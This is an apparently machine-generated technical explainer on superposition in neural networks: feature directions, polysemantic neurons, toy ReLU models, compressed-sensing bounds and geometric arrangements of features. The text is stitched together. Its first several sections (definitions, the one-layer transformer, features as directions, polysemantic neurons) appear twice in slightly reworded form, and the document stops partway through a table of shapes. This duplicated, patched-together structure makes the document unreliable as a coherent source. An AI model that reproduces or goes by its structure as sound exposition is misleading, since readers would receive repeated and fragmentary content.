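# Superposition and Monosemantic Features in Small Transformers

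## What are features, neurons and superposition?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores thousands of features as directions, some of them must overlap. Superposition matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, because overlap makes the network's individual units hard to interpret. Small networks trained on artificial data show superposition clearly, but researchers are less sure how much of it occurs in ordinary language models and how much it explains about them.

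### A one-layer transformer

Much of the work on text uses a transformer with a single layer, which is about the smallest language model with all the usual parts. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a set of parts that read from and write to a shared channel. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which the attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add their outputs. The attention layer adds information from the streams of earlier tokens. The MLP layer then multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it to the stream. Finally,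 an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the predicted probabilities. GPT-3 stacks 96 of these pairs of attention and MLP layers.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's activation vector. The residual stream has coordinates too, but they aren't usually called neurons, because the ReLU acts only on the MLP's coordinates. It acts on each one separately, so the choice of coordinates affects the result. For example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the vector is rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise before the ReLU and rotated back afterward, it comes out unchanged. This puts some pressure on features to line up with the MLP's coordinates during training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls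 such coordinates a privileged basis. Every part of the model reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same predictions.

In practice, though, some residual-stream coordinates in trained transformers carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They ruled out layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and rounding error, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations around the stream performed just as well, so the special coordinates are probably a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

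### Features as directions

"Feature" is harder to define than "neuron". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude properties nobody has described yet, such as unknown chemistry that a protein-folding network may use. They tentatively settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply to any particular network. A toy model, meaning a very small network trained on synthetic data, avoids this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the features and uses them as the input variables.

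A layer represents features linearly if each feature has a fixed direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Writing h for the activation vector, xᵢ for the value of feature i and Wᵢ for its direction:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Only this last step is linear, since whether a passage is in French is a complicated function of the tokens. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. There are also two reasons to expect this pattern. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it responds more strongly the better the input matches its weights. A later neuron can also compute the value of a linearly stored feature in one step, by taking a dot product with the right direction.

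Linearity is still an unproven assumption, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions it. The paper reports that scaling up the activations of one layer of an image classifier changed what later layers represented. On a strictly linear view, scaling should only have made the same features stronger.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common example from the image classifier InceptionV1 is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested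 whether some shared shape might explain these responses. They generated images that excite the neuron and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing a computation because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

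Polysemantic neurons also seem to be common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. I wouldn't count all the rest as polysemantic, since GPT-4 may have been bad at explaining neurons.

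## What are features, neurons and superposition?

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French. A layer with 512 dimensions can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores thousands of features as directions, some of them must overlap. Superposition matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, because overlap makes the network's individual units hard to interpret. Small networks trained on artificial data show superposition clearly. It is less settled how much superposition occurs in ordinary language models and how much it explains about them.

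### A one-layer transformer

Much of the work on text uses a transformer with one layer (GPT-3 has 96), which is about the smallest language model that has all the usual parts. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the transformer as a set of parts that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which the layer's two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), add their outputs. Attention adds information from the streams of earlier tokens. The MLP then multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a ReLU to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.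 A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the predicted probabilities.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's activation vector. The residual stream has coordinates too, but they are not usually called neurons. The difference is that the MLP applies a ReLU to each coordinate separately, so the choice of coordinates affects the result. The ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Training therefore somewhat favors features that line up with the MLP's coordinates, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such coordinates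 a privileged basis. Every part of the model reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same predictions.

In practice, though, some residual-stream coordinates in large trained transformers carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They ruled out layer normalisation (a rescaling step), found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations around the stream performed just as well, so the special coordinates are probably a side effect of training that the model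 doesn't need.

### Features as directions

"Feature" is harder to define than "neuron". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in the toy-model paper. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude any undiscovered chemistry that a protein-folding network may use. They tentatively settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply to a particular network. This problem doesn't arise in a toy model, a very small network trained on synthetic data, because the experimenter chooses the features and supplies them as the input variables.

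A layer represents features linearly if each feature has a fixed direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Writing h for the activation vector, xᵢ for the value of feature i and Wᵢ for its direction:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

A feature can be stored linearly, as a direction, even when computing it from the tokens is complicated, as with whether a passage is in French. The best-known example of linear storage comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. The way neurons work also gives reasons to expect this pattern. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it responds more strongly the better the input matches its weights. A later neuron can also pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, by taking a dot product with the right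 direction.

Linearity is still an unproven assumption, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions it. On a strictly linear view, scaling the activations of one layer should only make the same features stronger or weaker. When the paper tested this in an image classifier, the scaling changed what later layers represented.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

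A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard example from vision is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) generated images that excite this neuron to look for a shared shape that might explain its responses. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing a computation, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between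 them stands for 25 possible connections.

Polysemantic neurons also seem to be common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of the remaining neurons may not be polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have been poor at explaining them or unfamiliar with the concepts they represent. A commenter on the essay imagines a direction that tracks entropy, which would rise when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix. It would look polysemantic to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

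A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, which is a claim about feature directions rather than individual neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows this with two neurons and two features, whose values are x₁ and x₂. The features start out along the neuron axes, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees takes them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's value becomes 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the second's becomes 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so both neurons are now polysemantic. But the features aren't in superposition, because their directions are still at right angles and a dot product with the first direction returns exactly x₁. Rotating back restores two monosemantic neurons.

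A third feature can't be at right angles to both of the others, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions. If it lies halfway between them, at (0, 1), its dot product with each is 0.71. Whenever the third feature has the value 1, the readouts of the first two each pick up a false signal of 0.71, called interference. Rotation can't remove this interference because it doesn't change the angles between the directions.

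If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one feature. But finding polysemantic neurons does not show that the layer holds more features than neurons. Researchers disagree about how much of the polysemanticity in real models is due to superposition. Shi and colleagues add a condition to the definition of superposition: the feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Without the decoder requirement, directions that overlap too much for any feature to be recovered would count as stored features.

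### Why overlapping features can be recovered

A two-dimensional picture understates how many directions can fit in a larger space. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions exactly at right angles, but if any two may overlap by a small fixed amount, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of n small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving a value on the order of 1/√n, or about 0.04 in 512 dimensions. The number of directions grows exponentially because each one rules out only the directions in a cap around it, and the cap's share of the sphere shrinks exponentially with n.

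Small overlaps add up. If k other features are active at equal strength and the directions are random, the total interference is of the order of √(k/n). With five active features in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.1, which a ReLU with a suitable threshold could discard. With 500 active features, it is about 1, as large as the signal itself. Interference therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many the layer stores. This is why sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active, is central to the subject. Many features of text are presumably very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people whose names come up less than once in a million tokens.

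Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently, and store both in the single number h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are active, in which case h is 0 and both look absent. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second gives an error of p. For p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. The scheme needs the ReLU, because the best linear readout of h explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

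The general theory is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Infinitely many lists of feature values would produce the same activation vector, so the activation vector alone doesn't identify the true list. But if only a few of the true values are nonzero, often only one list is that sparse. If at most k of d features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k) is enough to recover their values, given suitable feature directions and a decoder that searches for sparse solutions.

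The theorems limit how much superposition is possible in a network, but they don't establish how much training produces. A network may not reach the limit, because the exact search is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues note, and a layer has only a matrix and a simple nonlinearity to work with. A single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k².

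### From sparse coding to small transformers

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but in a trained network they have to be found. Olshausen and Field studied this kind of problem in the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. The task is to find, given only the data, a set of directions such that each data point is a sum of a few of them. Computer scientists call this dictionary learning. Neuroscientists often think of biological neurons as sparsely coding their inputs, whereas interpretability researchers look for sparse features spread over many neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats recovering a network's features as a dictionary learning problem.

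The earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks known to Elhage and colleagues is in work on word vectors by Arora and colleagues. They suggested that the vector of a word with several senses may be a superposition of one vector per sense, so that "bank" would blend a vector for rivers with one for money. Olah and colleagues applied the idea to neurons in 2020. They found a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no matching car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is informative because the network mixed the car signal with others after it had already formed a clean car detector. A later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as they do not appear together. However, this is an observation about one feature in one network, and there is no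 independent list of the network's true features to check it against.

The 2022 toy models supplied such a list, since Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves. Part of their motive was safety. With a complete list of a model's features, one might hope to show that certain harmful computations are absent from it. They proposed three ways to get there:

1. Train models that have no superposition, so that each feature has its own neuron.
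2. Take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete set of directions for it, meaning more directions than dimensions.
3. Combine the two, by changing the model so that its directions become easier to find afterwards.

Toy models can easily be trained without superposition by penalizing the sum of the absolute activations, though this raises the loss. Language models have been harder. Researchers tried a different activation function, the softmax linear unit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons less interpretable. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time, which rules out superposition, but still got polysemantic neurons. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns directions from the activations of an already trained model.

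Towards Monosemanticity starts with a one-layer transformer for practical reasons. A small model probably has fewer features, so a smaller dictionary, which takes less compute to train, might cover them all. The model itself also takes little compute to train, so it can be trained for far longer than usual, which the paper suggests might give cleaner representations. Because only the unembedding follows the MLP, a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear and can nearly be read off the weights by multiplying matrices. But the paper acknowledges that features are especially likely to be directions in a layer whose output passes almost linearly to the logits, so success there is weaker evidence about models with many layers.

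## When does a small network store more features than it has dimensions?

A small network stores more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse enough that storing an extra one reduces error more than the added interference increases it. The network also needs a nonlinear output. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training networks to compress a list of feature values and then reconstruct it.

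### The experiment

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h with m dimensions, fewer than n. Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. To rebuild the input, the network multiplies h by the transpose of W, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

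h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Output i is therefore the dot product of h with feature i's own direction, plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. Elhage and colleagues call this the ReLU output model, and they compare it with a linear model that lacks only the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real task would depend on feature i.

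After training, the length of Wᵢ shows whether the network has kept feature i. It is close to 1 for a fully represented feature and 0 for a dropped one. Projecting the other features' directions onto Wᵢ shows whether feature i shares its dimension with them.

The main runs had 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before. The five most important features carry 83% of the total importance. The linear model represented only these five, at right angles to one another. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As sparsity rose, it represented more features, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important ones still had their own. At high sparsity every feature overlapped with others, and the biases turned negative. Networks with 80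 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Several outside groups, including some at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, reproduced these basic results.

### Benefit against interference

The linear model is easier to analyze. Independent, equally sparse features all have the same variance, σ² = p/3 − p²/4. If the bias takes care of the averages, the expected loss is

σ² × [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ]

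The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second sum is interference, which grows when two directions overlap.

In a linear model, letting features overlap cannot lower the minimum loss. The matrix WᵀW has rank at most m, and no matrix of that rank can bring the bracket below the sum of the n − m smallest importances. Storing the m most important features at right angles already reaches this minimum. Sparsity does not change the best W, because it enters only through σ², which multiplies the whole loss.

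Ignoring this can greatly increase the loss. Suppose 20 equally important features share 5 dimensions. Dropping 15 of them gives a loss of 15σ². A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that 20 directions of length 1 in 5 dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least 20 × 15/5 = 60, so keeping all 20 features at full length gives a loss of at least 60σ².

The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative interference differently. Consider inputs with at most one active feature, which are the typical case when features are very sparse. With 20 features and p = 0.01, for example, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have one, and under 2% have more. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the output for an inactive feature j is

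ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)

With a bias of zero, an overlap of −0.3 gives an output of 0, which is correct, so the negative interference causes no error. An overlap of +0.1 gives a false signal of 0.1, which a bias of −0.1 would remove. But the negative bias also reduces true signals, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a value of 0.05 becomes 0. Larger weights can restore the strong values but not the ones that the ReLU has already cut to zero.

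When two overlapping features are active together, even negative interference causes errors, because each feature reduces the other's output. Sparsity matters because sparse features are rarely active together.

### Two features in one dimension

The comparison Shi and colleagues make for two on-or-off features in one dimension can also be worked out by hand for the values used here. The network has one dimension, feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1.

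One option is to ignore feature 2, with W = (1, 0). Feature 1 comes back exactly. The output for feature 2 is a constant, and the best constant is its mean, p/2. The mean of x₂² is p/3, because the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance, so the cost is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and zero bias. As in the on-or-off case, the outputs are exact unless both features are active. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, then h = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform values has density 2(1 − t), so its mean square is the integral of 2t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the cost is

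p²(1 + I)/6

Superposition wins if this is less than the cost of ignoring feature 2. Dividing both costs by p and multiplying by 12 gives 2p(1 + I) < 4I − 3Ip, or

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

When the features are equally important, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, so they don't need to be very sparse. When I = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.16. The benefit of storing feature 2 is roughly proportional to p, while the interference is proportional to p². So if the features are sparse enough, the benefit outweighs the interference, however unimportant feature 2 is.

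The formula also suggests why the less important features shared dimensions first in the 20-feature runs. A network that already stores features 1 to 5 can add feature 6 only by pairing it with one of them, and pairing it with feature 5 does the least damage. Their importance ratio is 0.7, so sharing is better than leaving feature 6 out once p drops below 0.51. Pairing feature 6 with feature 1 would require p below 0.24. By the same reasoning, feature 7 would share with feature 4 once p fell to about 0.37, and feature 1 would keep its own dimension until p was about 0.07. These predictions are rough because they allow only opposite pairs, and the trained networks also used other arrangements.

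### How abrupt is the change?

Elhage and colleagues mapped the two-feature case by varying the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They also calculated the losses of three fixed arrangements: ignoring feature 2, ignoring feature 1, and storing the two in opposite directions. The maps of the trained networks and of the calculated losses both showed distinct regions for the three outcomes, which fits the formula. If feature 2 is more important, the alternative to superposition is to drop feature 1, and the threshold becomes 4/(5 + 2I). The superposition region therefore extends to the highest p at I = 1 and narrows on both sides, reaching only p = 0.16 at I = 0.1 and I = 10.

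*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the boundary a phase change because the best weights jump. When the features are equally important, the weight of feature 2 goes from 0 to −1 as p falls through 4/7. The loss is continuous there, since both solutions have a loss of about 0.109, but its slope with respect to p changes from 0.05 to 0.38. The paper reports similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions.

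The change is sharp partly because the comparison covers only a few arrangements. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, commenting on the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases, allowing any weights. In some regions the best weights moved smoothly as sparsity changed, which he thinks explains a blurry patch in the map of trained networks. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When features are dense and both important, the two weights can both be close to 1/√2, so that the network returns roughly the average of the two values for each feature. At equal importance the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and guessing its mean, so opposite directions also do better than this arrangement when p is below 4/7. Letting the opposite weights vary in length raises this threshold only slightly, to about 0.58.

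The choice of nonlinearity matters more. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the maps looked quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues, also at Redwood, analyzed a related model with a quadratic loss, and Shi and colleagues review this work. In that model, sharing dimensions can be optimal only if a feature's kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare large values. Very sparse features easily exceed this threshold, and for the features used here, kurtosis is about 1.8/p when p is small, or roughly 180 at p = 0.01. So sparsity favors superposition in both models, but the boundary's location depends on the details of the model.

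### Networks with thousands of features

With many features, each output receives interference from many small overlaps. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied this case for equally important and equally sparse features, using separate matrices for encoding and decoding. They found that the total interference on each output approaches a normal distribution as the network grows. The individual overlaps then hardly matter, and the loss depends on only three numbers: how strongly a feature reaches its own output, the bias, and the size of the interference. They built artificial weights with the best values of these three numbers and matched the loss of trained networks.

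One of their trained networks had 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time. It multiplied each feature by about 1.29 and applied a bias of about −0.18. Without interference, an input of 1 would produce an output of 1.11, an input of 0.5 would produce 0.47, and any input below 0.14 would produce zero. This makes the outputs for active features less accurate but helps keep those for hundreds of inactive features at zero. Cowsik and colleagues also showed that, for very sparse features, replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately can improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

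Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original model with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. They first extended the two-feature argument to a network that stores m features at right angles. If E of the n features are active on average, adding another feature opposite one of the stored ones brings a gain of order E/n and added interference of order (E/n)². Some superposition is therefore always better than none when features are sparse. The trained networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, though a network may still drop some features.

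In narrow networks, though, the features split into two groups. Some had directions of substantial length and the others had almost none, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Widening the network moved more features into the represented group until none remained outside. According to Guo and colleagues, this happens at a width of order

E log(n/E)

which is about 265 in their example, up to a constant factor. The reasoning again compares two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same whatever the width, while the interference from representing it falls as the network widens. Below the critical width, dropped features account for most of the loss, which grows in proportion to E. Well above it, the loss is mostly interference, which roughly halves when the width doubles and roughly quadruples when E doubles.

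Guo and colleagues call this transition continuous, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw an abrupt one. The two findings are compatible because each feature is either well represented or nearly absent, while the share of features represented rises smoothly with width. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones tended to get directions first. The rarest features then needed a wider network than before, although the overall loss was lower.

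### What can different decoders read back?

These experiments use one method to decode the hidden vector. When at most k of n features are active at once, the number of features a layer can usefully hold depends on the decoding method and on whether it must succeed on every input or only on typical ones.

The most demanding case is a single linear readout that must recover every feature to within a small error, whichever k features are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this requires a width nearly proportional to k². A width of order k² log n is enough. If no two feature directions overlap by more than μ, the interference on any feature is at most kμ, so μ must be about 1/k of the permitted error. Random directions have overlaps this small at that width.

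Showing that no other design does much better was harder. Separate encoding and reading directions might have helped, since interference comes only from the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's encoding direction. Garg and colleagues showed that if a layer is too narrow, at least 2k other features must still interfere significantly with some feature. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates those k features together makes the readout fail. They conclude that storing features linearly is a weaker property than being able to read them linearly, though researchers often treat them as the same.

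A decoder that searches for sparse solutions needs only the compressed-sensing width, of order k log(n/k). Basis pursuit, a standard method of this kind, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the hidden vector. For n = 10,000 features with k = 20 active, and ignoring constants, k log(n/k) is about 120 dimensions, compared with about 3,700 for k² log n.

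Even the best decoder depends on sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by storing red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red (one-third red, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two-thirds each of green and blue), so no decoder can tell them apart. Allowing at most two active colors removes the ambiguity, but the scheme can then no longer represent salmon.

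The ReLU output model adds a bias and a ReLU to a linear readout. Garg and colleagues proved that this doesn't remove the nearly quadratic requirement, even if the features are either on or off and the decoder only has to detect which are on. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output separates inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the linear readout would too.

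The theorem is consistent with the importance of the ReLU in the toy models, because it is about the worst combination of features, while training minimizes average error. If 20 other features are active in 512 dimensions and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference is typically about 0.2. If all 20 overlaps have the same sign, it is about 0.9, nearly as large as the signal, but such combinations are rare.

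Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a ReLU decoder with n on-or-off features in m dimensions. They proved that, with well-spread directions, it identifies the active features on almost all random inputs when up to about m/log n are active. A guarantee for every input holds only up to about √m active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, obtained a similar result for a linear readout with randomly chosen directions. For any fixed set of k active features, a width of order k log n keeps every error small with high probability.

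| Decoder | Requirement | Sufficient width, ignoring constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | Small error on every input | k² log n, nearly the minimum | Garg and colleagues |
| Linear readout, bias and ReLU | Identify active features on almost all random inputs | k log n | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| One linear readout, random directions | Small error for a fixed active set, with high probability | k log n | Vompa |
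| Sparse optimization | Exact values on every input | k log(n/k) | Shi and colleagues |

A linear readout works well on typical inputs, but the linear toy model never uses superposition because small individual errors can add up to a large total. Suppose that 10,000 equally sparse features share 500 dimensions, all with directions of length 1. A linear readout along those directions has an average squared error of at least (10,000 − 500)/500 = 19 times a feature's variance, while always guessing the mean would give an error equal to the variance. Most of the readout's error comes from small false signals on inactive features. These hardly affect a test of which features are active, but they all add to the squared error. The ReLU and negative bias set most of these signals to zero.

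In these results, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed. In the toy model, however, the average number of active features is pn, which rises as features are added. Elhage and colleagues point out that the compressed-sensing limit then restricts the number of features to a fixed multiple of the width for a given p. Ignoring constants, the multiple is 1/(p log(1/p)), or about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

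### Which assumptions are artificial?

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption about the data. Features of text often occur together or exclude one another, which changes how often overlapping directions interfere, and so which features can overlap with little loss. The features in the main experiments are also equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of feature values arbitrary, and say that an exponential or power law would have been just as natural. A different distribution would change the 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 in the two-feature calculation, and so the threshold of 4/7, but the benefit would still be proportional to p and the loss from interference to p².

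The experimenter also chooses how important each feature is in the toy model. Nobody has a list of features and their importances for a language model, where a feature matters to the extent that it improves predictions. This may depend on the context and on which other features are available. The toy model also receives its features as input, whereas a real layer has to compute them from its input, which can require more width than storing them.

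I think the choice of reconstruction as the task matters most. The reconstruction loss penalizes a false signal on every inactive feature, but a later layer may use only a few features and ignore the rest. A forum post, *alternative models of superposition*, changed the loss to count only errors on active features, which made it possible to fit dozens of features into two dimensions. The post reports about 30 hours of work and a lack of confidence in the result, but the result makes sense because the new loss ignores most of the interference. A real model's task presumably falls between these extremes, and the amount of superposition that is worthwhile would depend on where it falls.

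Some indirect evidence suggests that the toy model resembles larger ones. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss of open language models fell roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as the toy model predicts when it represents every feature. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but say that its mechanism has not yet been established.

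## How are the stored features arranged, and which ones overlap?

Toy models arrange independent, identical features in small regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. When some features tend to occur together, these correlations largely determine which directions overlap. Language models show clear signs of arrangements that reflect such correlations, but little evidence of the regular shapes.

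### How much of a dimension does each feature get?

Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of the available space by its feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up how far every feature's direction, including feature i's own, extends along Wᵢ. A feature has D = 1 if its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, while a dropped feature has D close to 0.

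In an opposite pair, the dot products with the first direction are 1 and −1, so each feature's dimensionality is D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309, and two more distant ones at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so D = 2/5. The dimensionalities of the five features add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Scherlis and colleagues that the dimensionalities of all the features cannot add up to more than the width of the layer.

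### Regular shapes

To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features and varied the sparsity. They counted the represented features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, then divided 30 by this total to get the average number of dimensions per feature. The average fell as sparsity rose, but it levelled off at 1 and, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2. At 1/2, the network stored about 60 features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

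The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at several fractions, each of which matches a shape:

| Shape | Features and dimensions | Dot products between directions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

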